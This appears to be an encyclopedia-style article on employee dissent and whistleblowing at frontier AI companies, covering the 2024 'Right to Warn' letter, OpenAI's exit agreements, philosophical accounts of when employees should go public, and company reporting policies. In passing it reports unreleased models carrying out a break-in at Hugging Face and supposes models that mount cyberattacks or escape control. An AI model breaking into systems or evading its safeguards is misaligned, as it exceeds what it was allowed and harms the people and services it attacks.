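# Researchers who dissent from their employers at frontier AI companies

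## How AI employees come into public conflict with their companies

A few companies, known as frontier AI companies, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of their researchers have concluded that their employer's strategy is dangerous and have said so, usually to managers and colleagues but sometimes to reporters, legislators or the public on X. Not all of them kept their jobs. The argument over what such researchers should do, and what their employers may ask of them, goes back at least to a staff revolt at Google in 2018 and grew much louder in 2026.

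### Why staff learn of risks first

Employees see the models before anyone else. A company first uses a new model for its own coding and research, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites evidence that this sometimes lasts a long time before public release. Staff may also use a different version from the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that, unlike a customer's chatbot, have permission to change the company's experimental code or launch its training runs.

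*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that by late 2026 both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. The sources said people inside the companies were debating whether to release such models at all, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Unreleased models had also carried out that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

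Regulators see much less of companies' internal models, which don't generate the user complaints, independent tests and scrutiny by rivals that products on the market do. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where drug companies must submit trial plans to the regulator before testing. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that newer rules in California, New York and the EU call for periodic private reports on internal models. But the California law, SB 53, gives the state summaries of risk without the test data behind them, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for checking those summaries independently. They describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee internal models, but only oversight could compel the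 companies to provide it.

AI companies sometimes let outsiders investigate them. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). But METR needed OpenAI's permission and came in after the break-in, whereas employees already have inside access. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in June 2024, rested on the argument that without effective government oversight, people like them were among the few who could hold the companies to account. However, a researcher may know one team's test results very well and the rest of the company's plans mostly by hearsay.

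### Dissent, whistleblowing and retaliation

Dissent is an employee's stated disagreement with the employer's strategy or conduct, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Whistleblowing is narrower, and most scholars start from the definition in *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 article by the management researchers Near and Miceli. It defines a whistleblower as a current or former member of an organisation who learns that it is doing something unlawful, immoral or outside its rightful authority, and tells a person or body with some power to act. That person or body may be inside the organisation. Near and Miceli rejected some scholars' view that only public disclosures count, partly because telling anyone can threaten the organisation by showing that someone has noticed the practice and wants it to stop.

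The phrase "outside its rightful authority" is difficult to interpret. Near and Miceli borrow from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an organisation acts legitimately when its members and the wider society accept that it may do what it does. For example, some firms used to make their workers buy the firm's products, but the rule lost its legitimacy when workers stopped accepting it. On this account, people who merely want to change a legitimate policy they dislike are dissenters, not whistleblowers.

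A researcher may think it reckless to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The race is lawful, and investors and customers accept it, so a researcher who objects looks like a dissenter rather than a whistleblower. But Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing also covers immoral practices, and they concede that whether a practice is illegitimate depends on the observer. The researcher can argue that gambling with other people's lives is immoral even when it is legal. Under this definition, the researcher could be considered either a dissenter or a whistleblower.

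*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that US legal protections for private-sector workers generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that warnings about AI safety tend to fall outside them. An employee who tells California that the company hid an incident it had to report is reporting a breach of law, but one who objects that the company is moving too fast or spending money on the wrong politicians is not. Most conflicts at AI companies have been over lawful conduct, which is why people disagree so much about how companies should treat dissenters.

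Retaliation is punishment for raising a concern, such as dismissal, demotion, exclusion from work, or loss of pay or shares. Near and Miceli treat it as a separate decision from whether to stop the practice, so an organisation can fix the problem and still punish the person who reported it. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found retaliation in 57 to 67 per cent of a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020. The percentage is a range because some cases had missing information. It probably overstates the danger for the average employee, because such lists leave out cases where a manager listened and quietly fixed the problem.

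### The forms dissent takes

Most dissent starts as an internal message, and most of it goes no further. At OpenAI in 2026, it was often about politics. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Some internal messages also became public. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on messages from Slack, the company's chat system.

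An employee whose manager doesn't resolve a concern can take it to the board or to a regulator. The signers of the 2024 letter wanted a verifiably anonymous way to reach both, and an independent expert body. In Beri and Baker's cases, half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80 per cent made their last report to someone outside it.

Open letters let employees share the risk of speaking out. Even so, six of the thirteen signers of a 2024 letter withheld their names, and only one of the seven named signers still worked at a frontier company. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. It accused no company, and with OpenAI's chief scientist among the signers, it can hardly be called dissent.

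Researchers who resign publicly give up the most and get the most attention. The economist Albert Hirschman called the two responses to a failing organisation exit (leaving it) and voice (speaking up to try to change it). A researcher who resigns with a public warning does both. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported a cluster of such departures from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. The size of the audience has varied enormously. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put Jan Leike's 2024 post on leaving OpenAI at 6.1 million views and Jacob Coxon's September 2026 post on leaving Anthropic at more than 100 million.

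Testimony differs in that an official asks for it. The speaker of New York's city council, Julie Menin, urged AI whistleblowers to testify on a package of AI bills and invited Coxon to a hearing in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A leak is an unauthorized disclosure of inside information, usually made anonymously to a reporter. Mills's two dozen anonymous sources are a recent example. Anonymity lets the source keep the job, but the public has to take the reporter's word for who the source is and how much they know.

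### What ties a researcher to the company

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in the United States, where employment is usually "at will", meaning that an employer may dismiss someone at any time for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. Retaliation is very hard to prove because the company can give no reason, or a reason other than the real one. Google DeepMind's London staff have somewhat more protection, since British law requires a fair reason for dismissal after a qualifying period.

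Technology companies pay researchers partly in equity that vests, meaning that the employee earns it by staying. Suppose a company grants 4,000 shares over four years, with none vesting until the end of the first year. Someone who leaves after eleven months gets nothing, but after twelve months they have 1,000 shares, and after two years 2,000. The unvested shares are a reason to stay and, for anyone who fears dismissal, a reason to keep quiet. Vested shares are supposed to be safe because the employee has already earned them, which is why people were so angry in 2024 when it emerged that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between their vested equity and their freedom to criticise the company. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had nearly $2 million at stake.

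Two kinds of contract restrict what people may say. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to disclose the company's non-public information, so revealing that a model failed an unpublished safety test may break it. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it uses only public facts. Calling the company's plans reckless after reading its own blog posts breaks this kind of agreement. Few people object to confidentiality as such, because the companies have real trade secrets and security worries. The signers of the 2024 letter objected to how broad the confidentiality agreements were, saying they could take their concerns only to the companies that might be failing to address them.

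However, a good AI researcher can find another job very easily. Curi describes pay packages that reached hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after people, favourable vesting schedules, and loose rules on what staff may post online. Near and Miceli's model predicts that people report wrongdoing more readily when they have other work to go to, and that an organisation punishes them less readily when it depends on them. The prediction has limits. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers said that the company had put its corporate interests before safety. Another job is also less useful to someone who objects to the whole AI race. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

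The people who speak up are unrepresentative of everyone who disagrees with their company. They tend to be in great demand, financially secure, or no longer at the company. A junior engineer with unvested shares and a visa that depends on the employer may hold the same views without anyone outside knowing.

Employees may stay quiet less from fear than from doubt that speaking up will change anything. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of American federal employees in which about 80 per cent named the prospect of results as one of the two things that would most encourage them to report, while about 40 per cent named protection from retaliation. Fear probably matters more at an AI company, since OpenAI's employees are easier to fire than federal ones, but a researcher who expects to be ignored still has little reason to take even a small risk.

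### Episodes from 2018 to 2026

| Date | Company | What happened | Form | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Google | Thousands of staff protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage | Open letter | Widely reported |
| December 2020 | Google | Timnit Gebru, co-lead of the ethical AI team, departs after a dispute over a research paper; she says Google fired her, Google says she resigned | Internal message | Widely reported |
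| May 2023 | Google | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, leaves in order to speak freely about risk | Public resignation | Lichtenberg |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign; Leike criticises the company's safety culture | Public resignation | Lichtenberg |
| June 2024 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Thirteen current and former employees call for a right to warn the public | Open letter | *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* |
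| January 2026 | OpenAI | The company dismisses a safety executive who had objected to a product launch, and denies any link | Internal objection | Sayidali and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Mrinank Sharma leaves the safeguards team, warning that the world is "in peril" | Public resignation | Lichtenberg |
| July 2026 | Several | More than 1,100 employees ask the US government to help make it possible to pace AI development | Open letter | *Pacing the Frontier* |
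| September 2026 | Anthropic | Jacob Coxon resigns, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives | Public resignation | Huamani |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | The company dismisses three safety researchers, who publish a letter to its safety oversight groups | Open letter | Chan |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | More than two dozen sources describe internal alarm over unreleased models | Anonymous disclosure | Mills |

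### Where the main views part

The signers of the 2024 letter hold that employees should be free to warn the public when no trustworthy internal route exists, and that no company should be able to buy their silence. The companies argue that safety work depends on trust, that careless disclosure can give secrets to rivals and attackers, and that concerns should go through internal channels. Some dissenters think that a researcher who believes the company is endangering the world has to leave, while others think that leaving just turns the work over to people who worry less. Sceptics doubt that an insider's forecast deserves special weight, since building a system doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society. Others think a lone employee is the wrong person to challenge a company, and would rather have a professional body or a union behind them.

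These conflicts are partly about values, specifically loyalty and who should decide how much risk the public runs, but much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for going public is much weaker if warnings raised inside a company change what it does. It is also weaker if public warnings in other industries mostly failed, or if those at AI companies have produced little besides headlines. What a researcher can reasonably be expected to do also depends on what has happened to the people who spoke up and how much the law would have protected them.

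## The case for a right to warn the public

Supporters of a right to warn want employees to be free to tell outsiders about a danger without losing their jobs or money, even if the company has broken no law. The best-known statement of the case is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024. Eleven of its thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The named signers were Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, along with Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked at DeepMind. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

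### The signers' argument

The signers begin with risks that the companies acknowledge, ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction. They think the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" can't fix this. OpenAI's board, for example, was supposed to put the company's mission ahead of its profits. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days and the board's membership changed.

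AI companies know what their models can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. In 2024 they had only weak duties to share any of this with governments and none to share it with the public, and the signers didn't trust all of them to volunteer it. Employees know some of it too, and Kokotajlo called them "some of the only people in a position to warn the public" in a statement that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI #8*. But their confidentiality agreements let them raise such things only with their employer.

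Hilton gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a published set of promises about testing models for dangerous abilities. Hilton thought it was well drafted. But if managers gave the testing team too little time, the public couldn't find out, and a team member who noticed could complain only to the company that had broken the promise. On this view, employees should be free to speak mainly because nobody else can check whether companies keep their word.

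Whistleblower law mostly covers illegal acts, so it doesn't help with risks that nobody has yet regulated. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that a new model will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks if a user gets around its safeguards. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds protections that its own staff consider easy to evade, misdescribes the test results in public, and releases the model. It is unclear whether any of this is illegal, so an employee fired for confidentially reporting the results to a government agency might have no legal remedy.

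The claim about weak duties is a little less accurate now that California, New York and the EU require some reports on internal models. The signers also based their demand on the absence of effective government oversight, which suggests that it would no longer apply if oversight became good enough. Bullock and Arnold would protect whistleblowers even then. They point out that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, has paid more than $2.2 billion to whistleblowers since 2012, although it has far more power to demand information than any AI regulator.

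### The four requests

The signers asked the companies to commit to four things:

1. They would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk, or use an employee's vested equity to punish such criticism.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff may also speak to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
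4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request caused most of the argument. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets whenever they saw fit. That was an exaggeration, because the signers accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. But the problem he raised is real, because the signers didn't say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and in practice it would probably be the employee.

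Saunders and Ziegler said the aim was to get companies to build a process that people would use. The blogger thezvi agreed that a company like OpenAI probably wouldn't build one unless failing to do so had consequences, but thought the fourth request went too far. In thezvi's view, the rule against disclosing secrets should stay, and someone who sees a grave enough danger should break it and accept the punishment. This asks a lot of the employee, and it means that the public hears only from people who are willing to be punished.

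Nanda said he had no particular complaint about his current or former employer. He signed partly to make clear that the letter wasn't just about OpenAI. Still, OpenAI's treatment of departing staff had brought most of the signers together.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When staff joined OpenAI, they signed paperwork that required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their equity, including what had already vested. A general release is normally just a waiver of legal claims, so few people gave the requirement much thought. When they left, they discovered that OpenAI's version was a long contract that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to reveal that the contract existed. Some had only a week to decide whether to sign.

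OpenAI had a second form of leverage over former employees. Its shares didn't trade on a stock market, so staff could sell them only in sales that the company organised. In at least two of these, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity while current employees could sell $10 million, according to CNBC reporting quoted by thezvi. People who kept their equity still had to worry about whether the company would let them sell it.

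Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and the company asked him to forecast AI progress. By 2024, he thought there was a 50 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a human can, would arrive by 2027. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent, according to a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald. In 2023, he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". He says that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed.

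He resigned in April 2024 and told OpenAI that he couldn't sign the exit agreement because he thought the policy was unethical. He expected to lose his vested equity, which made up roughly 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI but was "not sure what I'd want to say yet".

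His comment about the money spread widely. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, gives the order of events. Kokotajlo confirmed on 11 May that he had refused to sign. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed what the agreements contained, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his apology, in which he said of the equity provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

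Piper published company documents on 22 May that made it hard to believe Altman hadn't known about the equity provisions. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* recounts that Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had reportedly signed papers containing the provisions, while the chief operating officer had signed the restrictive exit agreement. Executives do sign documents they haven't read, so the signatures don't prove that Altman knew. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, said in a 2025 court declaration quoted by Fortune (2025) that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about it.

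On 23 May, six days after Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company would also drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and release people who had already agreed to it, except where the promise was mutual. Kwon apologised for "the distress this has caused".

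OpenAI released its former employees from the agreements unevenly. Some received an email saying only that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, could now criticise the company but apparently could not reveal that he had once promised not to, so he wrote to ask permission. Piper was still confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the agreements widely, because all of the half-dozen or so former employees she had been speaking to said they had been released. Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements, and said that summer that it had begun removing them and would not enforce the old ones.

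The episode strongly supports the signers' claim that contracts can silence people. According to an estimate cited by AIWI, more than 500 people may have signed, yet the public learned nothing of the terms until Kokotajlo refused. It is weaker evidence that the ban on criticism was the main reason people kept quiet. Beth Barnes, who signed such a contract when she left OpenAI and later worked at METR, said that fear of financial penalties never affected her decisions. She thought the biggest obstacles were confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power to make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. OpenAI's reversal left all three in place. Kokotajlo refused to sign anything when he left, but he still had to honour the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

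### When an employee may speak, and when they must

Philosophers were arguing about when employees should go public long before there were AI companies. The standard account is that of the American philosopher Richard De George, who developed it in the early 1980s while writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. De George thought that employees owe their employer some loyalty, so going public needs a justification. He held that it is permissible when:

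1. the company, through its product or policy, will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
2. the employee has reported the danger to their immediate superior; and
3. the superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has exhausted the other internal routes, up to the board if necessary.

It becomes a duty when, in addition:

4. the employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer; and
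5. the employee has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

De George concluded that Ford's engineers had no duty to go public. Critics thought he had set the bar much too high, but he added the two extra conditions because he didn't think morality could require people to wreck their careers over something they couldn't prove or couldn't change.

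Suppose a safety researcher believes that a model their company plans to build in two years has a one-in-ten chance of escaping human control and killing a great many people. The researcher is relying on long experience of the technology and of how managers respond to bad news, and has no failed test or damning memo. They can meet the two reporting conditions by talking to their manager and then to the board. The condition about harm is harder to meet, because De George wrote of harm that the company *will* do. But a bridge engineer who gave a new bridge a one-in-ten chance of collapsing would surely meet it, so the researcher probably does too if their estimate is reasonable.

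The researcher may therefore go public. They have no duty to, because they have no documents and, with several companies building similar models, little reason to think a warning would prevent the disaster. De George's account supports roughly what the signers asked for, a right to speak rather than a duty. But the permission he gives is only moral, and a company could agree that the researcher does nothing wrong by speaking and still dismiss them. To justify a promise of no retaliation, the signers also need their claim that the public has no other way of finding out.

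Michael Davis, another American philosopher, rejected De George's account in a 1996 article, *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*. He argued that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they report, that many of them expose wrongs that harm nobody in the ordinary sense, and that they usually pay more than morality asks anyone to pay to help strangers. If the point of whistleblowing were to prevent harm, few people would ever have a duty to do it. Davis thought the point was to avoid complicity. On his account, you must reveal what you know when:

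- it comes from your work for an organisation;
- you belong to that organisation voluntarily;
- you believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
- you believe that your work will contribute to the wrong if you don't reveal what you know;
- you are justified in both beliefs; and
- both beliefs are true.

This list doesn't require documents or a prospect of success, so lacking them no longer excuses the researcher, as it did under De George's account. Complicity is also a natural worry for safety researchers, because their work makes models easier to release and their presence reassures customers and regulators. Resigning may not end any complicity, because the company keeps using their work.

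The requirement that the researcher's beliefs be true is still a problem. If the wrong is the future catastrophe, nobody can tell whether the researcher has a duty to speak until it is too late to matter. It makes more sense to say that the wrong is gambling with people's lives without their consent, which is roughly what Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of in 2026. A reckless gamble is wrong when the company makes it, even if everyone survives. But the researcher must then be justified in believing that the gamble is reckless, and many equally well-informed colleagues will disagree. The requirement that the information come from work is also a problem, because it excludes forecasts based on published papers, though it allows knowledge of how the company treats its own safety tests.

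Davis's account makes a document much less important to a researcher's duty to speak, but good reasons remain just as important. Under either account, a researcher with only a bad feeling has no duty to speak.

### Why not wait for proof?

One reply to De George is that conclusive evidence of a catastrophe usually comes with the catastrophe itself, when it is too late for a warning to help. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who represented the former OpenAI employees for free, compared the right to warn to school fire alarms, which anyone who smells smoke may set off. Sayidali and colleagues think it would be foolish to wait for a disaster before legislating on AI, as Congress did in finance, where it strengthened whistleblower protections after Enron collapsed in 2001 and again after the 2008 crisis.

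A rough calculation shows why the stakes matter. Suppose that a false alarm costs $100 million in delays and lost secrets, that a disaster would cost $100 billion, and that a public warning has a one-in-twenty chance of averting it. The warning is then worth $5 billion if the disaster is really coming, so on average speaking out is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 2 per cent. Nobody could document a 2 per cent chance to the satisfaction of an impartial observer. The calculation still includes De George's condition about success, but the chance of success can be small when the stakes are large.

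If the $100 billion is replaced with human extinction, this reasoning implies that an employee should go public over almost any fear, however flimsy. The calculation also ignores the fact that people would stop listening after enough false alarms. The reply to De George therefore justifies going public without proof only when the researcher has good reasons, and the researcher is not the best judge of whether they do.

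If the researcher goes to a regulator or an independent expert body that can investigate in private, a false alarm might cost $1 million of investigators' time instead of $100 million. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold falls from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent. An investigator needs only a reason to look, and can ask for documents the researcher doesn't have. This is the strongest argument for the signers' second request, and it explains why they wanted people to use such a process first where one exists.

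Whether the warning contains secrets also matters. Researchers who fear a future catastrophe can say so, explain their reasoning and resign without disclosing anything confidential, as thezvi says Kokotajlo did. They need only two things from the company, freedom from agreements like OpenAI's and from punishment for criticism, and these are the least controversial of the requests. The law will probably not help them much, since Bullock and Arnold expect that even the main federal bill would not cover disclosures to the press or warnings about highly speculative harms.

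The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example, by contrast, has seen the results of the cyberattack tests. These are the kind of evidence De George asked for, so the employee comes much closer to having a duty to speak. But the evidence belongs to the company, and the employee can't show it to the public without breaking their confidentiality agreement.

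## The companies' case for confidentiality and internal reporting

AI companies accept that staff should be able to report a danger, but object to letting each employee decide who hears about it. In return for confidentiality, they offer protected ways to report inside the company and to governments.

### Why the companies keep secrets

A company may run many failed experiments, on computers that cost billions of dollars, before it finds a training method that works. A researcher can then reveal that method to a rival in one conversation. American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that tolerates leaks may lose the right to sue over them.

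Companies that stress safety also argue that a company with a six-month lead can use some of it for testing, time it would lose if a leak let rivals catch up. This argument holds only if the company would actually slow down, which the dissenting employee often doubts.

Theft by foreign governments is a more serious worry. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can train away its safeguards. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for China's benefit. He copied files for about a year, though he took no weights. A security team can't tell a conscientious leaker from a spy by looking at download logs, so companies forbid the copying itself. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts taking documents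 out of its computer systems as theft unless the law protects it, even if the employee has good intentions.

Some information needs to be kept secret only temporarily. Suppose an employee finds a prompt that gets a model to give real help with a biological weapon. Publishing the prompt would warn the public, but it would also help anyone who wants the weapon. The convention in the software industry is that the person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives developers 90 days to fix them. An AI company that relies on this argument needs to be working on a fix. If nobody knows how to fix the flaw, the public has more reason to be told that it exists, though still not how to exploit it.

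The best argument for confidentiality among safety staff is probably that it encourages candour. People looking for ways a model could go wrong have to write down half-formed worries and embarrassing results, and they will write down fewer if they expect the press to publish them. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote in their open letter that the dismissals, and what the company was saying about them, were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that it couldn't do its work without "a high degree of trust", Chan reported. Both worries are reasonable. Confidentiality makes people more candid only if they also trust the company not to punish them for what they write.

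Confidential reporting in aviation encourages candour without keeping hazards secret. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. It removes the names and publishes what it learns. NASA runs the system instead of the aviation regulator because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. By contrast, an AI company that relies on candour usually keeps the hazard secret as well as the reporter's name.

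Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have had public shareholders for years, which gives them a further reason for confidentiality. Under an American rule called Regulation FD, a listed company that gives important non-public information to selected investors must give it to everyone. Staff who tip off friends before bad news comes out may be guilty of insider trading. A researcher's post about a failed safety test could move the share price before anyone has checked the result, so it makes sense for a listed company to control who announces what. But this is an argument about timing and equal access, since Regulation FD's remedy is to tell everyone, and listed companies already have to describe their material risks to investors.

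### One employee and the whole picture

OpenAI tells staff that safety concerns are often best raised in ordinary meetings, because judging them can be "a high context endeavor". An employee who sees that a model failed a test may not know that another team has since added a filter, or that the test was faulty. Managers hear from all the teams. Unlike an employee who raises a false alarm in public, they also have to defend the company's final decision to the board and perhaps to a regulator or a court.

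The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg made a more general version of this argument in 2016, under the name "the unilateralist's curse". If 100 employees see the same worrying but harmless test result, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for a sign of catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If any of them may go to the press, the public will probably hear an alarm that nearly all the others would have rejected. Colleagues who talk to each other don't judge independently, so the real figure would differ, but talking first also helps prevent false alarms, and an internal channel makes people do it.

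The argument also applies to the companies. If five companies are each deciding whether to release a similar dangerous model, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. Managers may be accountable for all the evidence at their own company, but none is accountable for the whole industry, and their pay and reputation often depend on the release.

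So an employee has a strong reason to ask inside the company first and to take the answer seriously, as De George's conditions also required. But if the answer is bad or never comes, the argument about missing context is much weaker, because the employee asked for that context and didn't get it.

### What employees get in return

OpenAI publicly offers the most protection to staff who raise concerns. Its January 2026 policy bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which it defines as reasonably believing that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. The ban covers subtle retaliation, such as isolating someone, but not "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager could try to disguise punishment of a critic as one of these. Staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, and OpenAI says it can't use the service's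 metadata to identify them.

OpenAI's policy has one procedure for misconduct and another for safety concerns. A report of misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of the company's safety rules, goes to investigators. OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days and give an update within 30 days. A safety concern goes to the Compliance team, which consults experts and can pass it to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI doesn't consider this a formal investigation. The goal is to determine whether "the right decision makers" are deciding with enough information.

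This promise offers fairly little to a researcher who thinks the company's whole strategy is reckless. Compliance can conclude that the right executives knew about the objection and went ahead anyway, and the process will have worked as designed. OpenAI concedes that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's satisfaction. It also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate, because if so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is a fair description of most workplace arguments, but it is harder to accept when the decision puts people outside the company at risk.

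OpenAI is more permissive about reports to governments. Staff may go to a regulator, the police or Congress at any time without telling the company, and may report "potentially catastrophic safety issues" to California's attorney general. These permissions don't cover outside safety groups such as METR, and OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. So a researcher may take confidential test results to the attorney general but may not show them to an independent expert who could interpret them, unless OpenAI has arranged it. An appendix for the EU recognises that EU law sometimes protects disclosure to the media or civil society groups, for example when the danger to the public is imminent.

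Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of promises about safeguards for more capable models. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, still listed Anthropic as having no public policy. Anthropic published its policy after that and posted an update in March 2026. AIWI pointed out that this wasn't a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handled breaches of law and other misconduct under policies it hadn't published. According to Anthropic's summary of its voluntary commitments, staff also have an emergency system for dealing with harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

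Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their whistleblowing policies when AIWI wrote about OpenAI's revised one. Google and Meta have public codes of conduct that forbid retaliation, but these are general documents for the whole workforce. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, xAI explained that it kept its policy private because it "Only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason, because the policy would also be useful to people deciding whether to work at xAI and to anyone trying to judge whether silence from its staff is reassuring.

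| Company | Who may report | To whom | Anonymously? | Promise against retaliation | Speaking outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, interns, contractors and others working for it; in the EU, former staff too | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line | Yes | Yes, for concerns raised in good faith | Government bodies at any time; not outside safety groups without authorisation, apart from what the law protects |
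| Anthropic (published policy covers only its scaling promises) | Employees and board members; apparently research partners and evaluators | The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of those promises | Yes, through the NAVEX reporting tool | Yes | Told the Future of Life Institute that it protects external reporting; full terms not public |
| Google DeepMind | No published policy | No published policy | No published policy | Google's general code of conduct | No published policy |
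| Meta | No published policy | No published policy | No published policy | Meta's general code of conduct | No published policy |
| xAI | Employees, under a private policy | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Private policies may be better than they look from outside, and California now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel whether or not they publish its rules. But outsiders can't check how well any of the channels work. AIWI's *AI Companies* compared six companies, including all five in the table, and found that none published outcomes, such as how many reports they received and what happened to them.

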